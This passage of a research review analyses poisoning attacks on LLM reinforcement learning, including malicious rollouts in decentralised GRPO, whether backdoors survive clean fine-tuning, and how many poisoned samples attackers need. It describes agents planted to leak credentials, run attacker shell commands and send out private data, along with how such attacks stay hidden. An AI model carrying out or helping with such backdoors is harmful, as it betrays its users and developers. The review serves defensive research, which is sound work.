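Most of their experiments had four nodes, one of them malicious. Each iteration used 32 prompts with 12 rollouts each, and the attacker supplied 96 of the 384 rollouts. The attacker's share was three rollouts for every prompt with split groups, or all twelve rollouts for eight prompts with whole groups. Unlike SAPO's nodes, which sample from what others share, these nodes trained on everything they received.

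The honest nodes trained Qwen2.5 base models with 1.5 billion parameters. One version solved grade-school math problems in words, and the other, a coding model, solved math problems by writing Python programs. A response earned a reward of 1 if it contained the right answer in the expected format and 0 otherwise. The attacker had the reference answers and worked solutions to copy from. Blagoev and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds and report the averages over 100 iterations:

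| Planted behavior | What the attacker supplied | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant phrase at the start of the reasoning | Part of every group | In nearly 100% of responses within about 40 iterations |
| False sum for two and two | Whole groups | Attack success rate of about 90% |
| Unwanted code library | Part of every group | Attack success rate of over 50% |
| Needlessly long reasoning | Whole groups | Responses more than doubled in length |

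The phrase spread quickly, but the attacker contributed 3,840 rollouts over forty iterations, a poisoning rate of 25%. By comparison, Guo and colleagues poisoned about 2% of their prompts. For roughly the first 15 iterations, honest models often got a word or two of the phrase wrong. In a more extreme test, the attacker put a nonsense phrase into every sentence, and Blagoev and colleagues conclude that an attacker can plant practically any string.

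For the false sum, the attacker's solutions stated that two and two make five but still reached the right answer, so they passed the check. The honest models often carried the false value through to the end, and their accuracy fell significantly on held-out problems that required this sum. Such failures earn no reward, so the honest models' own rollouts should have weakened the attack somewhat. Blagoev and colleagues instead attribute the plateau at 90% to the models sometimes giving a different wrong result, such as three, which did not count as a success.

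The code library offered functions for basic arithmetic that Python already does. An attacker who owns such a library could add malicious code to it after developers have deployed the model. The success rate was lower here partly because many problems didn't need any of the library's functions. Honest models also called functions that the library did not contain, which crashes the program and may help explain why they earned noticeably less reward during this attack.

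In the attack on response length, the attacker sampled many responses from the model in training and submitted the longest ones that earned the reward. The model could already produce each of these responses, so the attacker did not need to invent any text.

### Larger models, missing answer keys and a KL penalty

Blagoev and colleagues repeated the attacks on Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters. They report attack success above 50% after 20 iterations, although most attacks took longer to work than on the smaller models. The code attack did no better than it had on those models, but the length attack had a much stronger effect, perhaps because larger models can write longer chains of reasoning. Three billion parameters is still very small, and no experiment tested a model close in size to INTELLECT-2.

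A project might withhold the reference answers so that participants can't submit a correct answer without doing the work. Blagoev and colleagues tested two attacks under this restriction, one using the phrase and the other using longer responses. The attacker generated several solutions to each problem, took the most common final answer as the likely correct one, and built the crafted rollout around it. Both attacks worked about as well as they did with the answer key.

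Grade-school problems probably made this easy. On harder problems, the most common answer would be wrong more often. A crafted rollout with a wrong answer earns no reward. If other rollouts in its group succeed, it gets a negative advantage, and training on it makes the planted phrase less likely. An attacker without answer keys must therefore be able to solve most of the problems.

The KL penalty also provided little protection, although it is one of the main reasons to expect reinforcement learning to dilute poison. Blagoev and colleagues left it out of their main experiments, then tested the phrase attack with weights of 0.01 and 0.1, which are 10 and 100 times the 0.001 that Jaghouar and colleagues used. Neither weight reduced the attack's success by much, and both made the models learn less in training without an attacker.

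### One advantage for every token

These attacks work because GRPO gives the whole rollout one score. Blagoev and colleagues made a single update for each batch, so the probability ratio $w_{i,t}$ is 1 and the clip has no effect. Without a KL penalty, rollout $i$ then contributes

$$\frac{A_i}{|y_i|}\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})$$

to the update, before averaging over the group. This is the SFT update for the same text, multiplied by the advantage and divided by the length. A crafted rollout with a positive advantage therefore works like an SFT example with extra weight. A token with probability $\pi$ gets a push proportional to $A_i(1-\pi)$, which is close to full strength if the policy would almost never have written that token.

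Giving every token the same advantage does less harm when the policy writes its own rollouts. Suppose the policy sometimes starts with a pleasantry that doesn't affect whether its answer is correct. The pleasantry appears in both successful and failed rollouts, so its positive and negative advantages roughly cancel over many prompts. An attacker can prevent this by adding the pleasantry only to correct answers. The update then reinforces the pleasantry along with the arithmetic that earned the reward.

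A standard correction for learning from text that another policy wrote divides each token's probability under the learner by its probability under the policy that produced it. If the attacker always writes a phrase that is extremely improbable under the learner, this ratio is close to zero, and so is the update. But an honest node can't tell from the text alone how probable it was under the sender's policy. The nodes in SAPO and in these experiments treat received text as their own, and INTELLECT-2's trainer also computed the probabilities from its own current policy.

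Finer rewards could help in principle. Blagoev and colleagues argue that rewards for individual reasoning steps would not be enough, because they check only certain points in a solution. In a blog post about the work, they suggest rewards for individual tokens, which could penalize an inserted phrase while still rewarding the correct reasoning around it. But in their paper they call an ideal defense of this kind impractical, since it would need a model that already performs the task well enough to judge every token.

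### How the attacker's share affects the pull

An attacker with a small share of a group has fewer rollouts, but each successful one gets a larger advantage. Blagoev and colleagues estimate the combined effect by multiplying the advantage of a poisoned rollout by the share of poisoned rollouts. They make the simplifying assumption that every poisoned rollout earns a reward of 1 and every honest one earns 0. If $q$ is the poisoned share of the group, the advantage of each poisoned rollout is $\sqrt{(1-q)/q}$, which is the earlier formula for $k$ successes among $N$ rollouts with $q=k/N$. The combined pull is therefore

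$$q\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}} = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

The pull is strongest, at 0.5, when half of the group is poisoned. It is 0.4 when a fifth is poisoned and 0.22 when a twentieth is, so cutting the poisoned share tenfold reduces the pull by only a little more than half. When the whole group is poisoned, the pull is zero because every rollout earns the same reward, so an attacker who supplies whole groups has to include some failures.

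The assumption that honest rollouts earn nothing is reasonable at the start of these experiments, when the base models wrote mostly incoherent text. It becomes less accurate as they learn. If a fraction $h$ of the honest rollouts earn the reward, the mean reward rises from $q$ to $q+(1-q)h$ and the pull becomes

$$q\sqrt{\frac{(1-q)(1-h)}{q+(1-q)h}}$$

This reduces to the first formula when $h=0$. The table shows how quickly the pull falls:

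| Poisoned share of the group | No honest rollouts correct | 40% correct | 80% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| One quarter | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| One fifth | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| One twentieth | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

Once honest models get 40% of their answers right, an attacker with one twentieth of the group has less than a fifth of the influence of an attacker with half. Blagoev and colleagues made a similar calculation with normally distributed honest rewards and concluded that the attacker's influence remains strong at an average honest reward of 0.4, even when the attacker's share is small. That seems right for a share of one fifth but overstated for one twentieth.

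The calculation also suggests that the phrase spread so fast because the attacker's rollouts were among the first to have both the right format and the right answer, so honest participants' models learned the phrase together with the format. A model that already answers most problems correctly would learn less from the attacker's rollouts. This fits the slower success on the 3-billion-parameter models, and Blagoev and colleagues give the same explanation.

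### What happened with smaller shares

Blagoev and colleagues also varied the share of malicious participants. The phrase attack failed with split groups when that share was very low, while the false-sum attack with whole groups lost little of its success as the share fell. They conclude that training with whole groups is easier to attack at low shares, because the attacker controls every rollout for the chosen prompts and no honest answer can reduce the advantage.

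The estimate does not fully support this explanation. A whole-group attacker can reach a pull of 0.5 within a poisoned group but supplies only some of the groups, so the pull averaged over the batch is half the attacker's share of the groups, or 0.125 for a share of one quarter and 0.025 for one twentieth. A split-group attacker with one twentieth of the rollouts has a pull of 0.22 when honest models get everything wrong and 0.06 when they get 40% right. By this calculation, splitting the groups should help the attacker until honest models answer nearly 80% of the problems correctly.

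A difference between the planted behaviors could explain the discrepancy. The phrase competes with the normal opening of every honest response, while the false sum competes only with correct versions of the same sum, which appear in only some problems, and the attacker can choose problems that call for it. Blagoev and colleagues also suspect that the models already gave five a reasonable probability as the answer. If so, fewer poisoned rollouts may have been enough, however the participants divided the work.

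Testing one behavior under both arrangements, with several different shares of malicious participants, would settle this. Blagoev and colleagues swapped the arrangements for the other three behaviors when they repeated their main experiments, but always with a quarter of the participants malicious. The results were similar for the phrase and the code library. Responses grew much longer with split groups than with whole groups, which is the direction the estimate predicts.

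### Whether these are backdoors

The inserted phrase and the added length are always-on behaviors. Long responses are harder to recognize as an attack than an odd phrase is, because they can be correct and relevant throughout.

The false sum is closer to a backdoor because the problem itself acts as the trigger, much like Ashcraft and Karra's naturally occurring triggers. But problems that call for the sum are common, and the attacker can't keep them out of a developer's tests. Accuracy dropped on these problems, so an ordinary math benchmark could reveal the damage.

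The code library can appear in a broader context, since any program that needs basic arithmetic could include it. Blagoev and colleagues trained and tested the coding model on math problems, and much of that data involves basic arithmetic. The behavior was almost always active in those tests. It remains unclear whether the library would also appear in other kinds of programs.

No published study appears to have planted a secret trigger through shared rollouts. The closest is *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev et al., 2026), in which a trigger word reduced the share of aligned responses from 80% to 6%. The backdoor still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training. However, the attack used pipeline parallelism, which splits the model itself across participants. The study therefore shows that a trigger can survive in a model that untrusted participants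 trained together, but not that text alone can plant one.

How an attacker could plant a secret trigger would depend on who chooses the prompts. In SAPO, nodes share their own questions with their rollouts, so an attacker would control both the prompt and the response, as in SFT. INTELLECT-2 assigned the prompts, and with split groups the participants agree on them. In either case, the trigger would have to occur in prompts the attacker did not write.

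A backdoor with a secret trigger would also spread differently from the phrase. Honest models that learned the phrase produced it in their own rollouts, which spread it further. If the trigger never occurred in honest nodes' prompts, their rollouts would not show the behavior, and only the attacker's rollouts would reinforce it. In Blagoev and colleagues' experiments, the attacker took part throughout training, so the results don't show how long even a behavior that needs no trigger would last after the attacker left.

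## The case from inherited backdoors that reinforcement learning leaves them in place

The attacker in Blagoev and colleagues' study submitted rollouts throughout training, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor before reinforcement learning begins. Many developers download a model that another company has trained, then adapt it with SFT and reinforcement learning. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give the example of Composer 2, which the software company Cursor built from a third-party model, Kimi K2.5. If the downloaded model has a backdoor, the developer's own clean training might remove it, strengthen it or leave it unchanged.

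The third view is that reinforcement learning mostly leaves the backdoor in place. In the experiments behind this view, researchers planted backdoors through pretraining or SFT, so the results show whether a backdoor persists through reinforcement learning but are not evidence that poisoned reinforcement-learning data can plant one.

The best-known early result is from *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) used supervised training to make models write vulnerable code when the prompt contained a trigger, such as a particular year. They then trained the models with PPO to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the backdoors stayed active. Zhan and colleagues note that in one configuration the models inserted vulnerabilities slightly more often after this training, which Hubinger and colleagues thought could be due to noise or improved capability. More recent studies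 test agents that run commands, and most of these studies use GRPO with a reward for completing tasks.

### What remains after clean supervised training

Zhan and colleagues used SFT to plant a backdoor in three coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The backdoor makes the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker's server when a certain comment appears in the code it is reading. To simulate a developer unaware of the backdoor, they then gave each model 3,000 updates of clean SFT on successful solutions to programming tasks, followed by 150 steps of GRPO on other programming tasks. The reward was 1 for fixing the problem, partial credit for a patch that resembled the correct one, and 0 for no patch.

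To measure attack success, they added the trigger to 100 unfinished agent sessions and checked whether the agent's next message issued the malicious command. They placed the trigger at a random position in the main test and at the earliest possible position in a second test, when the agent had done almost nothing.

| Model | Random position: after planting | After clean SFT | After GRPO | Earliest position: after clean SFT | After GRPO |
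|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

Clean SFT cut the attack's success by at least four fifths on every model. GRPO then changed the main result by no more than one percentage point. Throughout the reinforcement learning, the agents never issued the command in the 100 matching sessions without the trigger.

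As an agent, the 30B model solved 101 of 300 benchmark tasks before Zhan and colleagues planted the backdoor and only 20 afterwards, so a developer who compared it with a clean copy would have noticed the damage.

### Whether reinforcement learning doubled attack success

Zhan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning sometimes increases attack success. One of their main examples is the 30B model, whose attack success rate rose from 6% to 12%, or from 6 to 12 successes on the same 100 test inputs. The 95% Wilson confidence intervals are 2.8% to 12.5% for the first rate and 7.0% to 19.8% for the second. If the two tests were independent, the interval for the difference would run from about −2 to +14 percentage points, which includes zero.

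The tests were not independent, because both used the same inputs. A paired comparison looks only at the inputs on which the result changed. If reinforcement learning had no real effect, each of those would be equally likely to change in either direction. Zhan and colleagues do not report how many changed each way, but there are limits on what is possible:

| Inputs on which the attack began to work | Inputs on which it stopped working | Probability of an imbalance this large by chance |
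|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 7 | 1 | 7% |
| 8 | 2 | 11% |
| 12 | 6 | 24% |

The rise is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if the attack kept working on all six original inputs. Even then, it is one of twelve before-and-after comparisons in the main experiments, which also cover versions of the models with more persistent backdoors. Attack success rose in five comparisons, fell in three and stayed the same in four. One result with a 3% probability is not surprising among twelve comparisons.

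Hubinger and colleagues considered improved capability as one explanation for their own small increase. That explanation does not fit the 30B model well, because its score on the benchmark fell from 16 tasks to 14 during reinforcement learning.

An earlier round of experiments provides better evidence of amplification. In that round, some of the data used to plant the backdoor overlapped with the developer's clean data. Attack success on the 7B model rose from 51% to 70% with the trigger in the earliest position. Even under the least favorable pairing of the results, a change that large would happen by chance only about 4% of the time. But with the trigger in a random position, attack success on the same model rose only from 40% to 44%.

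Across the two rounds, nine of the seventeen comparisons showed an increase, three showed a decrease and five were ties. An imbalance this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they are not, because many share a model. The calculations also ignore differences between training runs, which could be larger than the differences between test inputs. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the increases would occur again. Their results are compatible with reinforcement learning occasionally strengthening a backdoor, but neither a developer nor an attacker could count on it.

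### Backdoors that start out strong

Most of Zhan and colleagues' backdoors were weak by the time GRPO began. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested one that was close to its maximum strength. They trained agents for customer service and web browsing, and the planted behavior was to send the user's private information to an attacker.

They planted the backdoor in two ways, both through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In the first, the attacker supplies some of the trajectories (records of an agent's observations and actions) that the developer trains on. Poisoning 100 trajectories, or 2.5% of the customer-service data, gave an attack success rate of 97.1%.

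In the second, the attacker poisons the trajectories without touching the dataset. Developers often collect trajectories from a stronger "teacher" model working in a live environment, and the attacker hides instructions in a web page or tool that the teacher uses. The teacher obeys them, and its trajectories teach the student model to do the same. This worked on 100% of customer-service tasks with 5% of the trajectories poisoned, and on 91.7% of web tasks with 2.3% poisoned. The trigger was the hidden instruction, which the agents already followed 17% and 41% of the time, respectively, without the poisoned training. The attack made an existing weakness much worse, whereas a typical backdoor creates a response to something the model would otherwise ignore.

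In Rathbun and colleagues' simulator attack, the poisoned environment changed the consequences of the agent's own actions. Boisvert and colleagues' attack, by contrast, uses the environment to corrupt examples that a student model then imitates, so the student doesn't have to discover the behavior.

Clean SFT weakened these backdoors far less than it weakened Zhan and colleagues'. After thousands of clean examples, attack success was still above 90% on customer-service tasks and at 100% on web tasks. The two studies differ in their models, tasks and clean data, so the reason for the gap is unclear. Most of the clean customer-service examples came from a general collection of tool-use data, and only 70 came from the airline domain in which Boisvert and colleagues tested the agents.

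For the reinforcement-learning test, Boisvert and colleagues started from a customer-service model with 5% of its SFT data poisoned. They ran GRPO on 200 clean tasks, none of which contained the trigger, with a reward only for completing the task:

| Stage | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| After poisoned SFT | 35.4% | 99.7% |
| After one pass of GRPO | 44.6% | 99.7% |
| After two passes | 45.6% | 99.7% |
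| After three passes | 45.3% | 99.6% |

The agent clearly learned something, and the backdoor survived. But the attack already worked almost every time, so this test could not have shown any strengthening. Moderate weakening would also have been hard to detect. A 99.7% success rate means odds of about 330 to 1, and if GRPO had cut those odds to a third, the rate would have fallen only to 99.1%.

In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) used SFT with a large share of poisoned examples to plant backdoors in coding agents with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They then trained the agents with GRPO on ordinary programming tasks, which changed attack success by less than two percentage points. On the 4B model, it went from 94.8% to 95.5% after six steps and 96.2% after twelve. On the 9B model, it went from 84.1% to 82.2% after twelve steps and 83.8% after twenty-two.

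In this case the attacker, rather than an unsuspecting developer, ran the reinforcement learning. Together, Zhan and colleagues and Syros and colleagues show that attackers can make a backdoor more persistent before they release a model, and can use reinforcement learning to hide the loss of ordinary performance that planting the backdoor causes.

### Backdoors that start in pretraining

All of these studies inserted the backdoor shortly before the clean training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) inserted it during pretraining instead. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with poisoned documents making up 0.1%. They then used clean SFT, DPO and RLVR with GRPO to turn each model into an agent that writes shell commands. The backdoor is meant to make the agent issue a command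 that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server when the trigger is present.

Hu and colleagues tried two kinds of trigger. One was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was a family of ordinary file paths that could appear in a user's own request. They trained three copies of each model from different random starting points and drew 32 responses to each test prompt. The first three columns of results give the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 contained the malicious command, averaged over the copies. The last two give the share of individual responses that did. All of the results are for the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document:

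| Trigger | Model | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO | Single responses, after SFT | Single responses, after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 0.6B | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| File path | 1.7B | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| File path | 4B | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% | 48.7% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 0.6B | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Rare string | 1.7B | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
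| Rare string | 4B | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% | 2.2% | 1.8% |

The headline figure of about 92% counts one or more successes in 32 tries as a success, so it is not comparable with the other studies' rates. In a single response, the 4B model issued the command about half the time. That rate could easily have risen or fallen, but it hardly changed. Models trained without poison never produced the command, and the poisoned models almost never produced it without the trigger. Traces of the backdoor also survived at much lower doses of poison.

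Clean SFT strengthened the backdoor here, the opposite of what Zhan and colleagues found. For the 4B model with the file-path trigger, the average rate by the 32-response measure rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after SFT. Hu and colleagues explain that the pretrained model had not yet learned the conversation format in which the agent gives commands. SFT taught it the format, and the association between trigger and command carried over to it. Zhan and colleagues' backdoor was already in the agent's format, so clean SFT could only interfere with it.

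The rate fell between DPO and GRPO in five of the six rows. With the rare string, it fell by about a quarter on the 4B model and by more than two fifths on the smaller ones. Hu and colleagues describe these declines as modest, which is fair in percentage points, but the weaker backdoors lost a good part of their strength proportionally, which is some evidence for dilution. The rates also varied widely between copies of the same model, ranging from 3.8% to 20.0% across the three 4B copies with the rare string after GRPO. Three copies are too few to establish how much of the decline would recur.

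### Why a missing trigger protects a backdoor

Clean reinforcement learning probably does so little to a backdoor because the planted behavior does not appear in rollouts without the trigger, so the reward cannot directly reinforce or discourage it. Boisvert and colleagues give much the same explanation for their result. Training can still change the backdoor indirectly, because the model uses the same parameters with and without the trigger.

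A first-order approximation makes this more precise. Let $x^*$ be an input with the trigger, $a^*$ the planted response, and $\eta$ the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. If a batch contains prompts $x_i$ with responses $y_i$, then, leaving out the averaging and length terms, one update changes the log-probability of the planted response by about

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x^*) \approx \eta \sum_i A_i\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a^*\mid x^*)\cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

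The dot product, which can be positive or negative, measures how much making $y_i$ more likely also makes the planted response more likely. SFT doesn't use advantages, so every $A_i$ is 1 and the effects add up. Zhan and colleagues derived an equivalent formula for SFT and measured the average overlap on clean data. It was negative for all three of their models, so a step of clean SFT should weaken the backdoor, and it did.

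The analysis does not cover reinforcement learning, but its formula suggests why GRPO would behave differently from SFT. Advantages within a GRPO group add up to zero. Suppose that eight clean rollouts each have an overlap of −0.5 with the planted response, and one of them succeeds. SFT on all eight would give a total of −4. GRPO gives the success an advantage of 2.65 and each failure −0.38, so the total is zero. Anything the eight rollouts have in common cancels, including the absence of the malicious command. Only the difference between successful and failed rollouts remains, and there is no particular reason for it to weaken or strengthen a backdoor. This would explain why attack success drifted slightly upward in some experiments and downward in others.

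The declines that Hu and colleagues reported could be an example of this kind of side effect. Their GRPO tasks required one correct shell command, and the prompts used to test the rare string also contained an ordinary shell task. Training that made the correct command more likely may have left less probability for the malicious one.

If the trigger did appear in training, the outcome would depend on whether the planted behavior affected the reward. Boisvert and colleagues' agents could leak the user's data and still finish the task, so a reward for completing tasks would not penalize the leak. In another of their attacks, the agent went to the attacker's website instead and completed only 5% of its tasks. Reinforcement learning with the trigger present would probably suppress that behavior, as long as the agent ignored the trigger and succeeded in some rollouts. Guo and colleagues designed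 their poisoned prompts so that the harmful behavior helped earn the reward, and the behavior increased during training.

None of these studies compares reinforcement learning on the same tasks with and without the trigger, which would test the explanation directly. So far, the evidence for this explanation is the arithmetic and the lack of any consistent change in attack success.

### Whether the runs were too short

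The reinforcement-learning runs may also have been too short, or their updates too small, to change the models much. This objection applies especially to Zhan and colleagues' experiment, where the learning rate was a hundred times lower for GRPO than for SFT. Their optimizer, AdamW, moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate in each update, so a parameter could move about 2,000 times as far over the 3,000 SFT updates as over the 150 GRPO updates. The agents also learned little during reinforcement learning. The 7B model improved from 20 to 27 solved tasks out of 300, the 3B model stayed at 20, and the 30B model got slightly worse, so there was little reason to expect this stage to remove a backdoor.

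The other studies are less vulnerable to the objection, though to varying degrees:

| Study | Length of the reinforcement learning | Effect on ordinary performance | Effect on attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhan and colleagues | 150 steps, up to 19,200 rollouts | Little or none | From −1 to +6 points |
| Boisvert and colleagues | 3 passes through 200 tasks | Task success up 10 points | −0.1 points |
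| Syros and colleagues, 4B | 12 steps, 768 rollouts | Terminal tasks up 11.5 points | +1.4 points |
| Syros and colleagues, 9B | 22 steps, 1,408 rollouts | Terminal tasks up 0.7 points | −0.3 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 10 passes through 200 tasks, about 32,000 rollouts | Large gain in correct commands | From −4.0 to +0.7 points since SFT |

Zhan and colleagues' row covers the unmodified backdoors in their main experiments.

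Syros and colleagues did the shortest runs. They state that reinforcement learning recovered most or all of the performance lost in planting the backdoor. This is true of the 4B model, but the 9B model's overall scores barely changed, and its improvement appeared mainly when they excluded tasks on which the agent ran out of time.

Hu and colleagues provide the best test. Their learning rate for GRPO was half the rate for SFT, and they used both a KL penalty and repeated updates on each batch. Based on a rough count of 250 updates, their GRPO could move a parameter more than sixty times as far as Zhan and colleagues' could. The agents became much better at writing commands, yet the strongest backdoor stayed at about 92%. It is hard to attribute this to ineffective training. But even this GRPO stage could move a parameter only about a thirtieth as far as the clean SFT that eroded Zhan and colleagues'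 backdoors.

The KL penalty could also have helped to preserve the backdoors, because it keeps the model close to its starting point, which in these experiments already had them. Syros and colleagues trained without a KL penalty and saw no greater loss of the backdoor, so the penalty was evidently not needed for it to survive their short runs.

Zhan and colleagues extended their clean SFT of the 7B model to test whether more of it would remove the backdoor. Another 3,100 updates on the same data lowered attack success only from 20% to 17%. From that point, 800 more updates on the same data lowered it to 16%, whereas 3,100 updates on examples the model had never seen lowered it to 2%. A backdoor can therefore look stable over one long stretch of clean training and then nearly disappear in another. The comparison does not prove that novelty made the difference, because the new examples were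 also failed attempts at tasks and the two continuations differed in length. A much longer reinforcement-learning run on a wide range of tasks might have a similar effect, but none of the four groups has tried one.

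## Whether the number of poisoned samples or their share decides

Guo and colleagues poisoned 200 prompts, about 2% of their training data. If an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned prompts, the same 200 would work in a dataset of a million, where they would be only 0.02%. If the attacker needs a fixed share, the larger dataset would take 20,000. Adding clean data therefore makes the attack harder only if the share matters. If the number matters, a larger dataset may even add risk, because it tends to have more contributors.

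In supervised training, the evidence mostly suggests that planting a backdoor takes a fixed number of poisoned samples rather than a fixed share of the data. There is much less evidence from reinforcement learning, and two of the main studies appear to disagree.

### A near-constant number in supervised training

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models.

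The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents were not enough at any size. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so their share fell by a factor of about 22 without weakening the attack.

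Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could have hidden some dilution of the poison by the extra clean data. To check this, Souly and colleagues also trained models of the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount of text. The attack was similarly effective, although the clean data varied only fourfold at each size.

The same pattern appeared with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. The researchers resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen, but the attack needed more samples when many of them fell into the same batch. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data, and that concentrating the samples in a few updates therefore wastes some of them.

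For fine-tuning, Souly and colleagues chose a harmful target. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, with datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 items. The number of poisoned samples again mattered far more than their share. The team fitted a formula to the results, in which $n$ is the size of the dataset and $k$ the number of poisoned samples:

$$\text{attack success rate} \approx 0.86\, n^{-0.86^{k}}$$

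By this formula, an attacker would need about 17 poisoned samples among 1,000 (1.7%) for a 50% success rate, and about 20 among 100,000 (0.02%). Other formulas would fit the experiments about as well, so this one may not hold for much larger datasets.

The number of poisoned samples needed is constant only for a given training setup. When the team planted the language switch in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, the attack's success rate passed 80% with 50 to 90 poisoned samples at all three dataset sizes. But with 1,000 items, lowering the learning-rate setting from 16 to 1 raised the number required from 20 to 90. Reinforcement learning often uses low learning rates. Guo and colleagues used a rate one-fiftieth of that in the Llama experiments, so there is no reason to expect the same counts to apply.

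The extra clean data in the Llama experiments consisted of harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The dataset also included harmful requests with refusals, but always exactly as many as there were poisoned samples. The experiments therefore show that unrelated data doesn't dilute the backdoor, but they didn't test what would happen if a developer added thousands of refusals without adding more poisoned samples.

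### Harmful actions and later training

The pretraining results concern harmless behaviors. Souly and colleagues could not measure harmful compliance at that stage, because a model without safety training will continue a harmful text with or without a backdoor. Gibberish is also an easy behavior to implant, since almost any string of random tokens counts as success.

Later training weakened or removed these backdoors. The team simulated safety training with German questions answered in English, which teaches the model not to use German. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success on GPT-3.5-turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 brought it close to zero on Pythia. In the Llama experiments, harmless fine-tuning eventually removed the backdoor if all the poisoned data came first. An attacker may therefore need more than 250 documents to leave a backdoor in the finished model, and the number may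 depend on how much clean training follows.

Hu and colleagues came closer to that situation, with a malicious shell command as the target and a full course of clean SFT, DPO and GRPO after pretraining. They lowered the dose for their 4-billion-parameter model with the rare-string trigger:

- At 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, or roughly 500,000 documents, the final model issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 20.0% of test prompts.
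- At 0.01%, or roughly 50,000 documents, it did so on 0.8%.
- At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it did so on 1.4%.

Even the lowest dose had an effect, since the model never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger. With the trigger, it issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, which means that between 0.04% and 1.4% of individual responses contained it. The backdoor was therefore very weak, even though the dose was ten times as many documents as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model produce gibberish.

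The result at each of these doses comes from a single training run. The two lower results are about 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, a difference that chance could easily produce. The run at 0.1% was the strongest of three that Hu and colleagues had trained at that dose, and the weakest reached only 3.8%, so the comparison probably exaggerates the drop. It also can't separate the effect of the number of poisoned samples from the effect of their share, because the corpus stayed the same size and both fell together.

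Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, varied the number of poisoned samples and their share separately. They used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that makes a 4-billion-parameter agent upload the user's credentials once the system date reaches a certain year. Across 161 training runs, they used 25 to 3,181 poisoned conversations and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted the backdoor as installed if the attack worked at least 90% of the time.

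No run with fewer than about 750 poisoned conversations met this standard, even when nearly half of the data was poisoned. Installation became common from about 1,000 poisoned conversations, but it showed no steady trend with the poisoned share of the data. Near the threshold, results depended heavily on chance. Four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost the same training loss, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

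The share instead affected how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When the poisoned conversations did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with the backdoor installed issued the malicious command on at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When the poisoned conversations did outnumber the clean ones, only 7 of 27 did. With too little clean data, the planted behavior tends toward appearing whether or not the trigger is present, so clean data helped hide this attack rather than prevent it.

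Pallakonda and colleagues conclude that a larger clean dataset does not protect against a fixed number of poisoned examples. Their results support this over a fourfold range of clean data, but poisoned examples were never scarce in that range. With 1,000 poisoned conversations and the most clean data they tried, the poisoned share was still 24%. The fine-tuning experiments by Souly and colleagues are better evidence about much smaller shares.

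### Two results from reinforcement learning

Guo and colleagues report that attack success stayed "largely similar" across several training mixtures that had more clean prompts but the same number of poisoned ones. They also trained on the 200 poisoned prompts alone. Compared with those runs, adding the clean data cut the poisoned share from 100% to about 2% but changed attack success by only −0.6 to +3.8 percentage points.

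This is the most direct evidence that the number of poisoned samples, rather than their share, determines whether the attack works in reinforcement learning. But the shares compared are still fairly large, so we can infer little from it about 200 poisoned prompts in a million. Also, none of the clean tasks rewarded a refusal, so, as in the Llama experiments, nothing in the clean data directly counteracted the backdoor.

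Mixing spread the poisoned prompts over more updates, which may have helped the attacker. Souly and colleagues found that this makes each poisoned sample more effective in supervised training. If the same is true of GRPO, this gain could have masked a small loss from dilution.

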